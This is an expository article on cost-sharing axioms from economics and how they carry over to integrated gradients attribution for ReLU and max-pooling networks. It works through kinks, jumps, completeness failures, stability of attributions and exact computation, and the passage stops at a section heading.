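# Cost-sharing axioms for functions with kinks and jumps, and what they imply for explaining ReLU networks

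## What do the cost-sharing axioms say, and where do they assume smooth functions?

Attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Suppose a network scores a loan application at 0.9 and would score a blank application at 0.1. An attribution method divides the 0.8 difference among income, debts, age and the other entries on the form. Integrated gradients, one of the best-known of these methods, uses a formula from cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of producing several goods together among those goods. The formula adds up derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as a single input changes. Many networks and many cost functions have points where those derivatives do not exist.

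Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1974 in a book on nonatomic games, which have a continuum of individually negligible players. According to Tauman's *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan used it in 1978 to set telephone rates that share the cost of the service among its users, and in 1982 two pairs of economists justified it by axioms, properties that a reasonable cost-sharing rule should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the formula to neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and called it integrated gradients.

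### Two problems with one structure

A cost-sharing problem consists of a list of quantities $a=(a_1,\dots,a_k)$, one for each good, and a cost function $f$, where $f(x)$ is the cost of producing the bundle $x$ and $f(0)=0$. A cost-sharing rule gives each good a price per unit, and the good's share of the total cost is its price times its quantity.

An attribution problem consists of a model $f$ with a single numerical output, an input $x$, and a baseline $x'$, which is the reference input that $x$ is compared with. For an image, the baseline is often a black picture. An attribution rule returns one number for each input coordinate.

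| Cost sharing | Attribution | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| cost function | model | $f$ |
| quantities demanded | input | $a$ or $x$ |
| producing nothing | baseline | $0$ or $x'$ |
| total cost | change in output | $f(a)$ or $f(x)-f(x')$ |
| cost share of good $i$ | attribution of input $i$ | $A_i$ |
| price per unit | attribution per unit of change in the input | $A_i/(x_i-x_i')$ |

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines a cost-sharing problem as an attribution problem with three restrictions: the baseline is zero, the input has no negative entries, and $f$ never falls when an input rises. Attribution problems for networks need not meet any of these restrictions. For example, a higher debt can lower a loan score, in which case the attribution to debt should be negative.

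### The axioms

Several of the examples below come from Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. If two goods together cost 100 to make, their shares come to 100. Economists call this cost sharing or efficiency.
- *Additivity*: if $f$ is the sum of two functions, each attribution for $f$ is the sum of the attributions for the two parts. A firm can price the labour and the raw materials separately and add the results. *Linearity* goes one step further, so that doubling $f$ also doubles every attribution.
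- *Dummy*: an input that never affects the function receives zero. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2$, the second input receives nothing.
- *Non-decreasing positivity*: if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the function, no attribution is negative. For $f=x_1x_2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, neither input may receive less than zero.
- *Consistency*: splitting one good into several interchangeable ones, or merging them, leaves the price per unit unchanged. If red and blue cars cost the same to make, a red car and a blue car have the same price, which is the price of a car.
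- *Rescaling invariance*: changing the unit in which an input is measured does not change its attribution. Going from kilograms to tons multiplies the price per unit by 1,000 and divides the quantity by 1,000.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values at the input and at the baseline, they receive equal attributions. For any function of $x_1+x_2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each receives half of the change.
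- *Implementation invariance*: two programs that compute the same function receive the same attributions. One program might return the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly, and another might compute $x_2$ plus the excess of $x_1$ over $x_2$, if there is any.

Economists don't need to state the last of these, because they start from the cost function itself rather than a program that computes it. For networks, it rules out two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that both can give different attributions to networks with identical outputs, because both methods pass credit backwards through the layers.

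Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, uses monotonicity, an axiom closely related to positivity: if $f-g$ never falls as quantities rise, every price under $f$ is at least as high as under $g$. The two axioms are equivalent given additivity and a class of functions that contains $f-g$, because the prices for $f$ are then the prices for $g$ plus the non-negative prices for $f-g$. For models, rescaling invariance must also cover shifts of the zero point, as in converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) gives this example and calls the property affine scale invariance.

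Some of these axioms follow from others. Consistency implies symmetry, because relabelling the goods is a special case of regrouping them. Consistency and rescaling invariance together imply dummy, by an argument of Haimanko's. Suppose a good with price $p$ has no effect on cost. We replace it with two new goods, where a unit of the first counts as a quarter of a unit of the old good and a unit of the second counts as three quarters. By consistency and rescaling invariance, their prices are $p/4$ and $3p/4$. But neither new good affects the cost, so swapping them changes nothing, and by symmetry their prices are equal. Therefore $p=0$.

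### Adding up derivatives along a path

A path method starts with a curve $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t=0$ to the input at $t=1$. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(f)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

The partial derivative measures how $f$ responds to a small change in input $i$ alone, and $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the rate at which that input changes at time $t$. Their product is the rate at which input $i$ changes the output, and the integral adds up these contributions along the path. Completeness holds because, by the chain rule, the products for all inputs sum to the rate of change of $f$ along the path, which integrates to $f(x)-f(x')$.

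Integrated gradients is the path method for the straight line:

$$IG_i(f)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

With the baseline at zero, the integral alone is the Aumann-Shapley price of good $i$. In Samet and Tauman's interpretation, the firm makes the bundle in tiny steps, always in the final proportions, and charges each good its current marginal cost at every step. The price is the average of those charges.

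On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both inputs of $f=x_1x_2^2$ equal $t$. The derivative in the first input is $x_2^2=t^2$, which integrates to $1/3$. The derivative in the second is $2x_1x_2=2t^2$, which integrates to $2/3$. The attributions $(1/3,\,2/3)$ sum to 1, the change in $f$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, in general, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents.

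Other paths give different attributions. If $x_1$ moves to 1 first, $f$ stays at zero during that move, so $x_2$ receives the full attribution and the result is $(0,1)$. If $x_2$ moves first, the result is $(1,0)$. The Shapley-Shubik method, another classical rule, averages the attributions over all the orders in which the inputs can switch one at a time from baseline to final value, which gives $(1/2,1/2)$ here. Completeness, linearity, dummy and positivity do not favour the straight line over this average.

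The consistency axiom rules out the Shapley-Shubik method because it requires cars that have the same effect on cost to have the same price. Suppose a firm makes one red car and two blue ones at a cost of $(x_1+x_2)^3$, or 27 in total. Under Shapley-Shubik, the red car adds 1 to the cost if it comes first and $27-8=19$ if it comes last, so its price is the average, 10. That leaves 17 for the blue cars, or 8.5 each, even though color doesn't affect cost. Averaging marginal cost along the straight line from zero output to $(1,2)$ instead gives every car a price of 9.

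### What the classical theorems cover

In 1982, Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and independently Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman, proved that exactly one rule satisfies the axioms. In Samet and Tauman's version, the theorem covers the class of all cost functions, for any number of goods, that are zero at zero and continuously differentiable. This means that their partial derivatives exist everywhere and vary continuously. The Aumann-Shapley prices are the only ones that satisfy completeness, additivity, positivity, consistency and rescaling invariance on this class.

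Samet and Tauman also studied pricing rules without completeness, the axiom that prices must cover the cost exactly. The other four axioms (consistency, rescaling, additivity and positivity) are satisfied by exactly the rules that take a weighted sum of the marginal costs along the straight line, with any non-negative weights that are the same for all cost functions. Putting a total weight of one at the end of the line gives marginal cost pricing. Adding completeness forces the weights to be uniform, so the rule averages the marginal costs evenly along the line. The proof needs continuous derivatives to approximate the cost function and its slopes together with polynomials.

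Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proves a theorem that uses fewer axioms and admits more rules. It concerns cost functions that are zero at zero, continuously differentiable and non-decreasing in every good, and rules whose shares are never negative. Such a rule satisfies additivity, dummy and completeness if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no input ever decreases on the way from zero to its final value. The average may run over infinitely many paths, which Friedman's earlier working paper, *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, already allowed. Integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik both belong to this family, and singling out one member requires further axioms. According to Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, rescaling invariance is enough if the rule also charges average cost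 whenever the goods are homogeneous, like the cars above.

Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem to conclude that path methods are the only attribution methods for networks that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The theorem does not support that conclusion. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that Friedman considered only non-decreasing functions and non-negative shares, while a network's output can rise and fall and needs attributions of both signs. If negative attributions are allowed, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy all four axioms.

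For example, let $f=x_1x_2$, and let the path go once around the unit square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to the start, and then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Along this path, $x_1$ increases only while $x_2=0$, which adds nothing to its attribution, and decreases while $x_2=1$, which adds $-1$. The attributions are $(-1,2)$. They sum to $f(1,1)-f(0,0)=1$, as required, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though increasing it never lowers $f$ on the square. The axiom of non-decreasing positivity rules this out. By adding it, Lundstrom and colleagues recovered Friedman's conclusion for any baseline and for functions that both rise and fall. Their theorem still covers only functions with continuous derivatives.

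A uniqueness theorem holds only for the class of functions it specifies. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) observes that a rule that is unique across all cost functions may not be unique on a smaller class, where the axioms constrain fewer cases. If the class is enlarged instead, the rule's formula may be undefined for the added functions. Smoothness conditions remain standard in current work. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states the characterization of integrated gradients for functions that are differentiable along the straight line, with an integrable gradient. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves uniqueness for any fixed, continuously differentiable path, and it also assumes smooth functions.

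### What a kink and a jump do to the gradient

The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at a point. It exists in the full sense when these derivatives together predict the effect of a small step in any direction. A kink is a set of points where a continuous function has no gradient in this sense. A jump is a set of points where a function is discontinuous.

The most familiar source of kinks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Its derivative is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, and does not exist at $z=0$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so an explanation based only on the gradient at that input would give $x$ no credit for the rise. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1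 on the first half and 0 on the second, so integrated gradients gives $x$ a credit of $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The missing derivative at $x=1$ does not affect this result, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral.

In a network, a ReLU is usually applied to a weighted sum of many inputs, so its kink is a line for two inputs and a plane for three, rather than a point. A network made only of weighted sums, constants and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces, each with a constant gradient, that join continuously at the kinks.

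Max pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of a small group of values, such as the responses at four neighbouring positions. The graph of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is two sloping planes that meet in a V-shaped crease above the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. The gradient is $(1,0)$ where $x_1$ is larger and $(0,1)$ where $x_2$ is larger. On the diagonal, raising $x_1$ alone increases the function at a rate of 1, but lowering $x_1$ alone leaves it unchanged, so the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ does not exist.

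Integrated gradients can violate completeness when a function has a jump. Let $f$ be 1 if $x_1+x_2\ge 1$ and 0 otherwise, as in a model that approves an application once a total reaches a threshold. Decision trees are combinations of such comparisons. The gradient of $f$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, which the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses at a single point. The attributions therefore sum to 0, but completeness requires them to sum to 1, the increase in $f$.

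### Why economists met the same trouble

A cost function usually gives the lowest cost of producing a bundle. As quantities grow, the cheapest way to produce the bundle can change abruptly, for instance when a low-cost supplier runs out, and marginal costs then jump. Haimanko notes that such functions are typically non-differentiable and, in many applications, piecewise linear, and proves that the five axioms still determine a unique rule for piecewise-linear costs.

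Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) give a numerical example in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*. Two depots hold 20 units each, and two destinations, A and B, need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the near depot costs 10 to A and 15 to B. From the far depot it costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. While total demand is below 20, the near depot supplies both destinations, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B. Above 20, an extra unit for A has to come from the far depot, at 1,000. An extra unit for B costs 1,005, which is 15 to ship it from the near depot plus the additional 990 to supply one of A's units from the far depot instead. The cost function therefore has a kink wherever total demand is 20.

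The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(20,20)$ crosses this kink once, halfway along, so the formula averages the marginal costs on the two sides. This gives prices of 505 for A and 510 for B, which recover exactly the total cost of 20,300. Charging the final marginal costs would collect 40,100, almost twice the total cost. Billing each destination for its own shipments would charge A 20,000 and B only 300, although A is cheaper to reach from either depot.

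The Aumann-Shapley formula fails for some other least-cost problems. Samet and colleagues consider two goods that share a single resource. The firm needs at least $x_1$ units of it for the first good and at least $x_2$ for the second, and the same units serve both, so the least cost is $\max(x_1,x_2)$. The straight line from zero to the quantities $(1,1)$ lies entirely on the fold $x_1=x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so the formula gives no prices. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same function and end points to show that integrated gradients can be undefined for a network with ReLU or max pooling.

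## When does a ReLU or max-pooling network actually break the formula?

The formula fails for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ because the straight line from baseline to input lies entirely on the kink. Far more often, the line only crosses a kink, and the formula then works as well as it does for a smooth function.

### Crossing a kink

Let $F(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$, with a straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. At the point $(t,t)$ the ReLU's input is $3t-1$, so the gradient is $(0,0)$ before $t=1/3$ and $(2,1)$ after it. The ReLU is on for two thirds of the path, so the attributions are $2\times\tfrac23=\tfrac43$ and $1\times\tfrac23=\tfrac23$. They sum to 2, which is the change in $F$. The gradient is undefined at $t=1/3$, but a single point again makes no difference to the attributions.

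Any piecewise-linear network behaves in this way if the line crosses its kinks at finitely many points. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, contains the derivation. On each flat region $m$ the network computes $F(x)=a_m\cdot x+b_m$, where $a_m$ is the gradient there. Let $\Delta x=x-x'$, and suppose the line passes through region $m$ between times $\tau_{m-1}$ and $\tau_m$. During that time $F$ changes by $(a_m\cdot\Delta x)(\tau_m-\tau_{m-1})$. Because $F$ is continuous, its value at the end of one interval is its value at the start of the next, so these changes add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. Separating each product $a_m\cdot\Delta x$ into its terms, one per input, gives the attributions:

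$$IG_i(F)=\Delta x_i\sum_m a_{m,i}\,(\tau_m-\tau_{m-1}).$$

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey require $F$ to be differentiable on the whole straight line. This condition excludes even the single ReLU above and is much stricter than necessary for completeness.

### Running inside a kink

For $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the diagonal, this derivation fails at the step that divides the total change between the inputs. The line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the border between the regions where $F=x_1$ and $F=x_2$. Both expressions are correct on the line and give a total change of 1, but one assigns the whole change to $x_1$ and the other assigns it to $x_2$.

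A single ReLU can cause the problem. Along the same line, the input to the ReLU in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is zero at every point. The gradient is $(0,0)$ on one side and $(1,-1)$ on the other, so the attributions could be $(0,0)$, $(1,-1)$ or anything in between. Each of these pairs sums to 0, the change in $F$, so completeness doesn't rule any of them out.

A tie inside the network does not always produce a kink in its output. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ equals $x_1-x_2$. Both ReLUs have input zero along the whole diagonal $x_1=x_2$, but the function's gradient is $(1,-1)$ everywhere. Integrated gradients depends on whether the function as a whole has a gradient on the path, not on whether every component does.

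### Why "differentiable almost everywhere" is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues' completeness proposition for integrated gradients requires only that $F$ be differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no length on a line, no area in a plane and no volume in space. A footnote specifies that $F$ must be continuous everywhere and that each partial derivative may be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. It adds that networks of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators satisfy this condition.

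ReLU and max-pooling networks are differentiable almost everywhere. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that any network built from maxima and real-analytic layers (smooth layers with a convergent power series around each point) can lack a gradient only on a set of measure zero. This does not guarantee completeness, because the formula uses derivatives only on the path, and the whole path can lie inside that set. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is differentiable everywhere in the square except on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, which has no area but is the entire path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

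Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead define a path method only where the partial derivatives exist along the path at almost every time $t$ between 0 and 1. This correctly excludes the maximum on the diagonal. It doesn't guarantee completeness either, because a function can also rise on a set of times with total length zero.

The simplest example is a threshold function, which rises in a single jump. The footnote's continuity condition excludes it, but not the Cantor function, which is continuous. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Cantor function equals $1/2$ on the middle third, $1/4$ and $3/4$ on the middle thirds of the two remaining intervals, and so on. These flat stretches have a total length of $\tfrac13+\tfrac29+\tfrac4{27}+\dots=1$, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, yet the function rises from 0 to 1 without a jump. Integrated gradients therefore gives its one input an attribution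 of 0, but completeness requires 1. No ReLU network computes the Cantor function exactly, so this gap in the proposition is not a practical danger.

The median of three numbers is a more relevant example, because a small ReLU network can compute it. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) writes the median as a combination of maxima and minima, which reduce to ReLUs. At any point $(t,t,t)$ on the path from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, changing one input leaves the median at $t$, because the other two inputs still equal $t$. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and equal zero along the whole path. Integrated gradients returns $(0,0,0)$, although the median rises from 0 to 1.

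The median meets both the footnote's condition and the condition on the path, but completeness still fails. The path again runs inside a kink, and it moves all three inputs together, while each partial derivative describes the effect of moving one input alone.

A condition that does suffice has two parts. Let $g(t)=F(x'+t\,\Delta x)$ be the output along the line.

- *Absolute continuity*: $g$ is the integral of its own slope, so that over any stretch of the path the integral of $g'$ equals the change in $g$.
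- *Chain rule on the path*: for almost every $t$, the partial derivatives exist and $g'(t)=\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i$, with each term integrable.

Summing the attributions then gives the integral of $g'$, which is $g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x')$. Unlike threshold functions and the Cantor function, a piecewise-linear network is always absolutely continuous, because its slopes are bounded. For such a network, only the chain rule can fail, either because partial derivatives don't exist, as with the maximum, or because they add up to the wrong slope, as with the median. The chain rule holds wherever the network is differentiable, which is a stronger condition than having partial derivatives, so the formula holds if no stretch of the path lies within a kink.

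### How often does a path run inside a kink?

A ReLU or max-pooling network practically never breaks the formula for inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The kinks of a piecewise-linear network lie in finitely many hyperplanes, flat sets with one dimension fewer than the input space. A straight line with two points in a hyperplane lies entirely in it, so the path can run inside a kink only if one of these hyperplanes contains both the baseline and the input. For a fixed baseline, the inputs for which this happens lie in finitely many hyperplanes through the baseline, which have measure zero.

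Pixels in photographs and scanned digits take a limited number of values rather than following a continuous distribution, and neighbours often have the same value. Boustany (2024) points out in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* that areas of uniform intensity are common on flat surfaces and around the edges of objects, so a max-pooling window often contains identical values. The integrated gradients path from a black baseline multiplies every pixel by the same factor $t$, so pixels that are equal in the image stay equal along the whole path.

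Max pooling usually follows a convolution, a layer that applies the same small filter $w$ and the same constant $b$ at every position. If two neighbouring positions cover the image patches $p$ and $q$, their responses are $w\cdot p+b$ and $w\cdot q+b$. The constant $b$ cancels in the difference, which is $w\cdot(p-q)$. The hyperplane where the two responses tie therefore always contains the black image, whatever the value of $b$. A lone ReLU is much safer because it switches at $w\cdot x+b=0$, which includes the black image only if $b$ is zero.

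Many of these ties are harmless. The black background of a handwritten digit produces many ties, but its pixels are black in both the baseline and the input, so their factor $x_i-x_i'$ is zero and any finite derivative gives them an attribution of zero. A tie between two negative responses is also harmless if a ReLU then sets both to zero. A tie can affect the attributions when two identical patches that are not black share the largest response in a pooling window and that response is positive, as might happen in a stretch of clear sky. The credit for that response can then go to the pixels under either patch. In the first pooling layer, the choice moves credit by about a pixel. In later layers, it can move credit further because adjacent positions correspond to parts of the image that are farther apart.

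Two sets of experiments suggest how often ties occur, although both concern gradients with respect to the network's weights, not its inputs. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units each. For each draw, they went through MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed every gradient twice, setting the ReLU's slope at zero first to 0 and then to 1. The two results can differ only if some ReLU receives exactly zero. They differed for every draw in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40% of draws in 32-bit, and for none in 64-bit. Even in the affected draws, few batches of images produced a difference. Rounding causes these ties by turning very small numbers into exact zeros.

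Boustany ran a similar test on max pooling, comparing two ways of passing a gradient back through a window with a tied maximum. With a small convolutional network on MNIST in 32-bit arithmetic, the resulting gradients differed on every batch of 128 images, but in 98.78% of cases the difference was no larger than rounding error. With a larger network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the difference exceeded rounding error in all batches at 16 bits, about 47% at 32 bits and none at 64 bits.

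Using 64-bit arithmetic does not necessarily remove the ties that matter for attributions. Suppose two identical patches tie. The derivative of the winning response with respect to the filter $w$ is the patch, which is the same whichever position wins. The derivative with respect to the pixels is $w$ placed over the winning patch, so it depends on which position wins. A test on weight gradients therefore cannot detect the ties that uniform image regions create.

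Boustany's results fit this account. At 64 bits, the experiments still detected ties for every draw of the weights, but their effects on the weight gradient cancel up to rounding. For integrated gradients, accidental ties from rounding are, if anything, less serious than ties between identical patches, because they usually affect only one of the points at which a program samples the path, while identical patches tie at all of them.

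### Attributions that jump as the input crosses the fold

Attributions can be unstable even when the input is only near a fold. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and positive inputs, the larger input receives the entire attribution. At $(1.001,\,1)$ the attributions are $(1.001,\,0)$, and at $(1,\,1.001)$ they are $(0,\,1.001)$. As the input crosses the diagonal at $(1,1)$, the attributions jump from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, although the output hardly changes. No value assigned at $(1,1)$ can remove this jump. The natural compromise, an equal division of $(1/2,1/2)$, still differs from the attributions on either side by half a unit per input. Any rule that agrees with integrated gradients wherever the formula is defined is therefore discontinuous in the input.

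Lundstrom and colleagues prove that attributions for networks with ReLU or max may fail to be Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Their counterexample is $F(y_1,y_2)=|y_1-y_2|$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and the two inputs $(1,\,1+\varepsilon/2)$ and $(1,\,1-\varepsilon/2)$, which lie a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. The attribution to $y_1$ is $-1$ at the first input and $+1$ at the second (the printed proof reverses the signs, which doesn't affect the argument). This gap of 2 remains however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, so the attribution is not even continuous, which is a stronger failure than the theorem's wording suggests. The explanation is also awkward to read, because the output is only $\varepsilon/2$ at both inputs, yet it is explained by two attributions of size about 1 that nearly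 cancel and that swap signs when $y_2$ changes slightly.

For smooth functions the same theorem gives a guarantee. Suppose that the gradient of $F$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, that the partial derivative in input $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, and that input $i$ ranges over an interval of length $r_i$. Then the attribution to input $i$ is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most

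$$M+\tfrac12\,r_i L .$$

The term $M$ accounts for the change in the distance that input $i$ travels. The other term accounts for the difference in gradient between the old and new paths. It has a factor of one half because both paths start at the baseline, so on average they are half as far apart as their end points. There is no finite $L$ at a kink, so the bound does not apply there.

Attributions don't jump when the path only crosses a kink. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$, the switching time is $1/(2x_1+x_2)$, which varies smoothly as the input moves, and the attributions vary with it. In a piecewise-linear network with a fixed baseline, the attributions can jump only at inputs whose path runs inside a kink. These inputs lie on the hyperplanes through the baseline described above.

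The straight line causes the jump, not the basic axioms, which the Shapley-Shubik average over orders also satisfies. That average uses only the function's values at combinations of baseline and input coordinates, so its attributions are continuous whenever the function is. For the maximum at $(1,\,1+\varepsilon)$, it gives $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole change because $x_1$ limits the output, while Shapley-Shubik gives each input half. They call the preference between these results somewhat subjective, and at $(1,3)$ it may well be. But at $(1,\,1.001)$ integrated gradients still gives $x_1$ all the credit, and the case for an equal split looks much stronger.

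### Exact attributions from finitely many gradients

Away from ties, a piecewise-linear network has an advantage over a smooth one because its attributions are a finite sum, which a program can compute exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur first did this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Earlier implementations approximated the integral by evaluating the gradient at evenly spaced points.

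Their algorithm, ExactLine, follows the straight line through the network layer by layer and records where the behaviour changes. A layer of weighted sums turns a line segment into another line segment and adds no break points. At a ReLU layer, suppose that unit $i$ receives $Q_i$ at the start of a segment and $R_i$ at its end. The received value passes through zero at the fraction

$$\alpha=\frac{-Q_i}{R_i-Q_i}$$

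of the way along, and if $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 the algorithm cuts the segment there. For the ReLU in the first example, which receives $-1$ at the start and 2 at the end, this gives $\alpha=1/3$. At a max-pooling layer the algorithm follows the current largest entry until another overtakes it, and cuts there. Each piece then goes through the next layer separately. Once no cuts remain to be made, the program evaluates the gradient at the midpoint of each piece, multiplies it by the distance that each input travels in that piece, and adds the results.

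Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the errors of the usual approximation by comparing it with the exact values. They tested three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, using every image in the test set and a black baseline. Following the standard advice, they increased the number of sample points until the attributions summed to roughly the change in output. The mean relative errors in the attributions were still 25%, 24% and 45%. A correct sum is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are correct, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

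More sampling fixes this with fairly little extra computation. The table shows the average number of gradient evaluations per image for the exact method and for two approximations with an error within 5%. It leaves out images that needed more than 1,000 sample points. The left-hand sum, the usual approximation, uses the gradient at the start of each step, while the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the start and the end.

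| Network | Exact | Left-hand sum | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore recommend the trapezoidal rule for everyday use, and the exact method for finding out in advance how many points a given network needs. For every network, though, the trapezoidal rule did worse than the simpler sums on some images. On some images, five points gave an accurate result by luck, while four or six gave a very poor one. *SyReNN* (2021) describes a later network-analysis tool that computes integrated gradients by the same exact method, as a weighted sum of finitely many gradients.

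The method is exact only where the gradient exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the gradient is constant on each piece for networks whose only kinks come from ReLUs, but their proof includes the qualification "when it is well-defined". They note that a function can be linear along a segment without being linear in the space around it. The maximum on the diagonal is such a case. The algorithm finds a single piece with slope 1, then evaluates the gradient at its midpoint, which lies on the fold. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on the same line, the formula for the break point becomes $0/0$.

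None of the networks in their experiments used max pooling, so the error figures don't cover the layer where persistent ties are most likely. The algorithm can handle max pooling, but while it took seconds on the networks they tested, it took more than an hour on large image-recognition networks because their pooling layers are very large.

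## How much of the characterization survives when the path only crosses kinks?

When the straight line only crosses kinks, integrated gradients exists, its attributions add up to the change in output, and it is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms. Uniqueness needs a separate proof here because the classical theorems cover only functions with continuous derivatives. They don't rule out a second rule that agrees with integrated gradients on every smooth function but differs from it on a function with a kink. The proof bounds the kinked function between smooth ones. Economists used it for transportation costs in 1984, and a similar argument for neural networks appeared in 2022.

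### From axioms to weighted averages of slopes

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, under linearity and dummy, an input's attribution depends only on the partial derivative in that input. If $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative in input $i$, then $F-G$ does not vary with input $i$, so dummy gives $A_i(F-G)=0$ and linearity gives $A_i(F)=A_i(G)$. For example, $x_1$ must receive the same attribution in $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2+x_2^5$. This step also works for piecewise-linear functions, because the slopes in input $i$ determine such a function up to a term that does not involve input $i$.

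Non-decreasing positivity also orders attributions by slope. Suppose that input $i$ increases from its baseline value $x_i'$ to $x_i$, and that the slope of $F$ in input $i$ is never negative. The axiom does not apply directly, because $F$ may decrease in other inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore add a linear function of the other inputs, steep enough that the sum does not decrease in any input. By the dummy axiom, the added function contributes nothing to $A_i$, so $A_i(F)\ge 0$. Therefore, a function with a larger slope in input $i$ never gives that input a smaller attribution. The function $x_i$, which has slope 1, must give input $i$ an attribution of exactly $x_i-x_i'$.

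At this point $A_i$ is a positive linear functional: it turns each slope function into a number, respects sums and multiples, and never turns a non-negative function into a negative number. The Riesz representation theorem says that every positive linear functional on the continuous functions on a closed box is an integral against exactly one measure, a fixed way of spreading weight over the box. Every polynomial is the slope of another polynomial, and polynomials approximate all continuous functions, so the theorem applies and gives

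$$A_i(F)=\int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\lambda_i ,$$

where the measure $\lambda_i$ has total weight $x_i-x_i'$ and does not depend on $F$. Integrated gradients spreads this weight evenly along the straight line. A rule that moves $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, puts the weight for $x_1$ on the bottom edge of the square and the weight for $x_2$ on the right-hand edge. Completeness ties the measures for different inputs together, and by Friedman's theorem the result is always an average of monotone path methods.

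The Riesz theorem fixes the functional only for continuous slopes, so it does not cover kinks, where the slope jumps. This problem does not arise when goods come in whole units. Moulin and Vohra (2003) study that case in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* and find that the basic methods charge costs step by step along a fixed chain of demand vectors. Only finitely many steps are possible below any given demand, so a linear rule is a list of weights, one for each step, and it applies to every cost function.

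### Trapping a discontinuous slope

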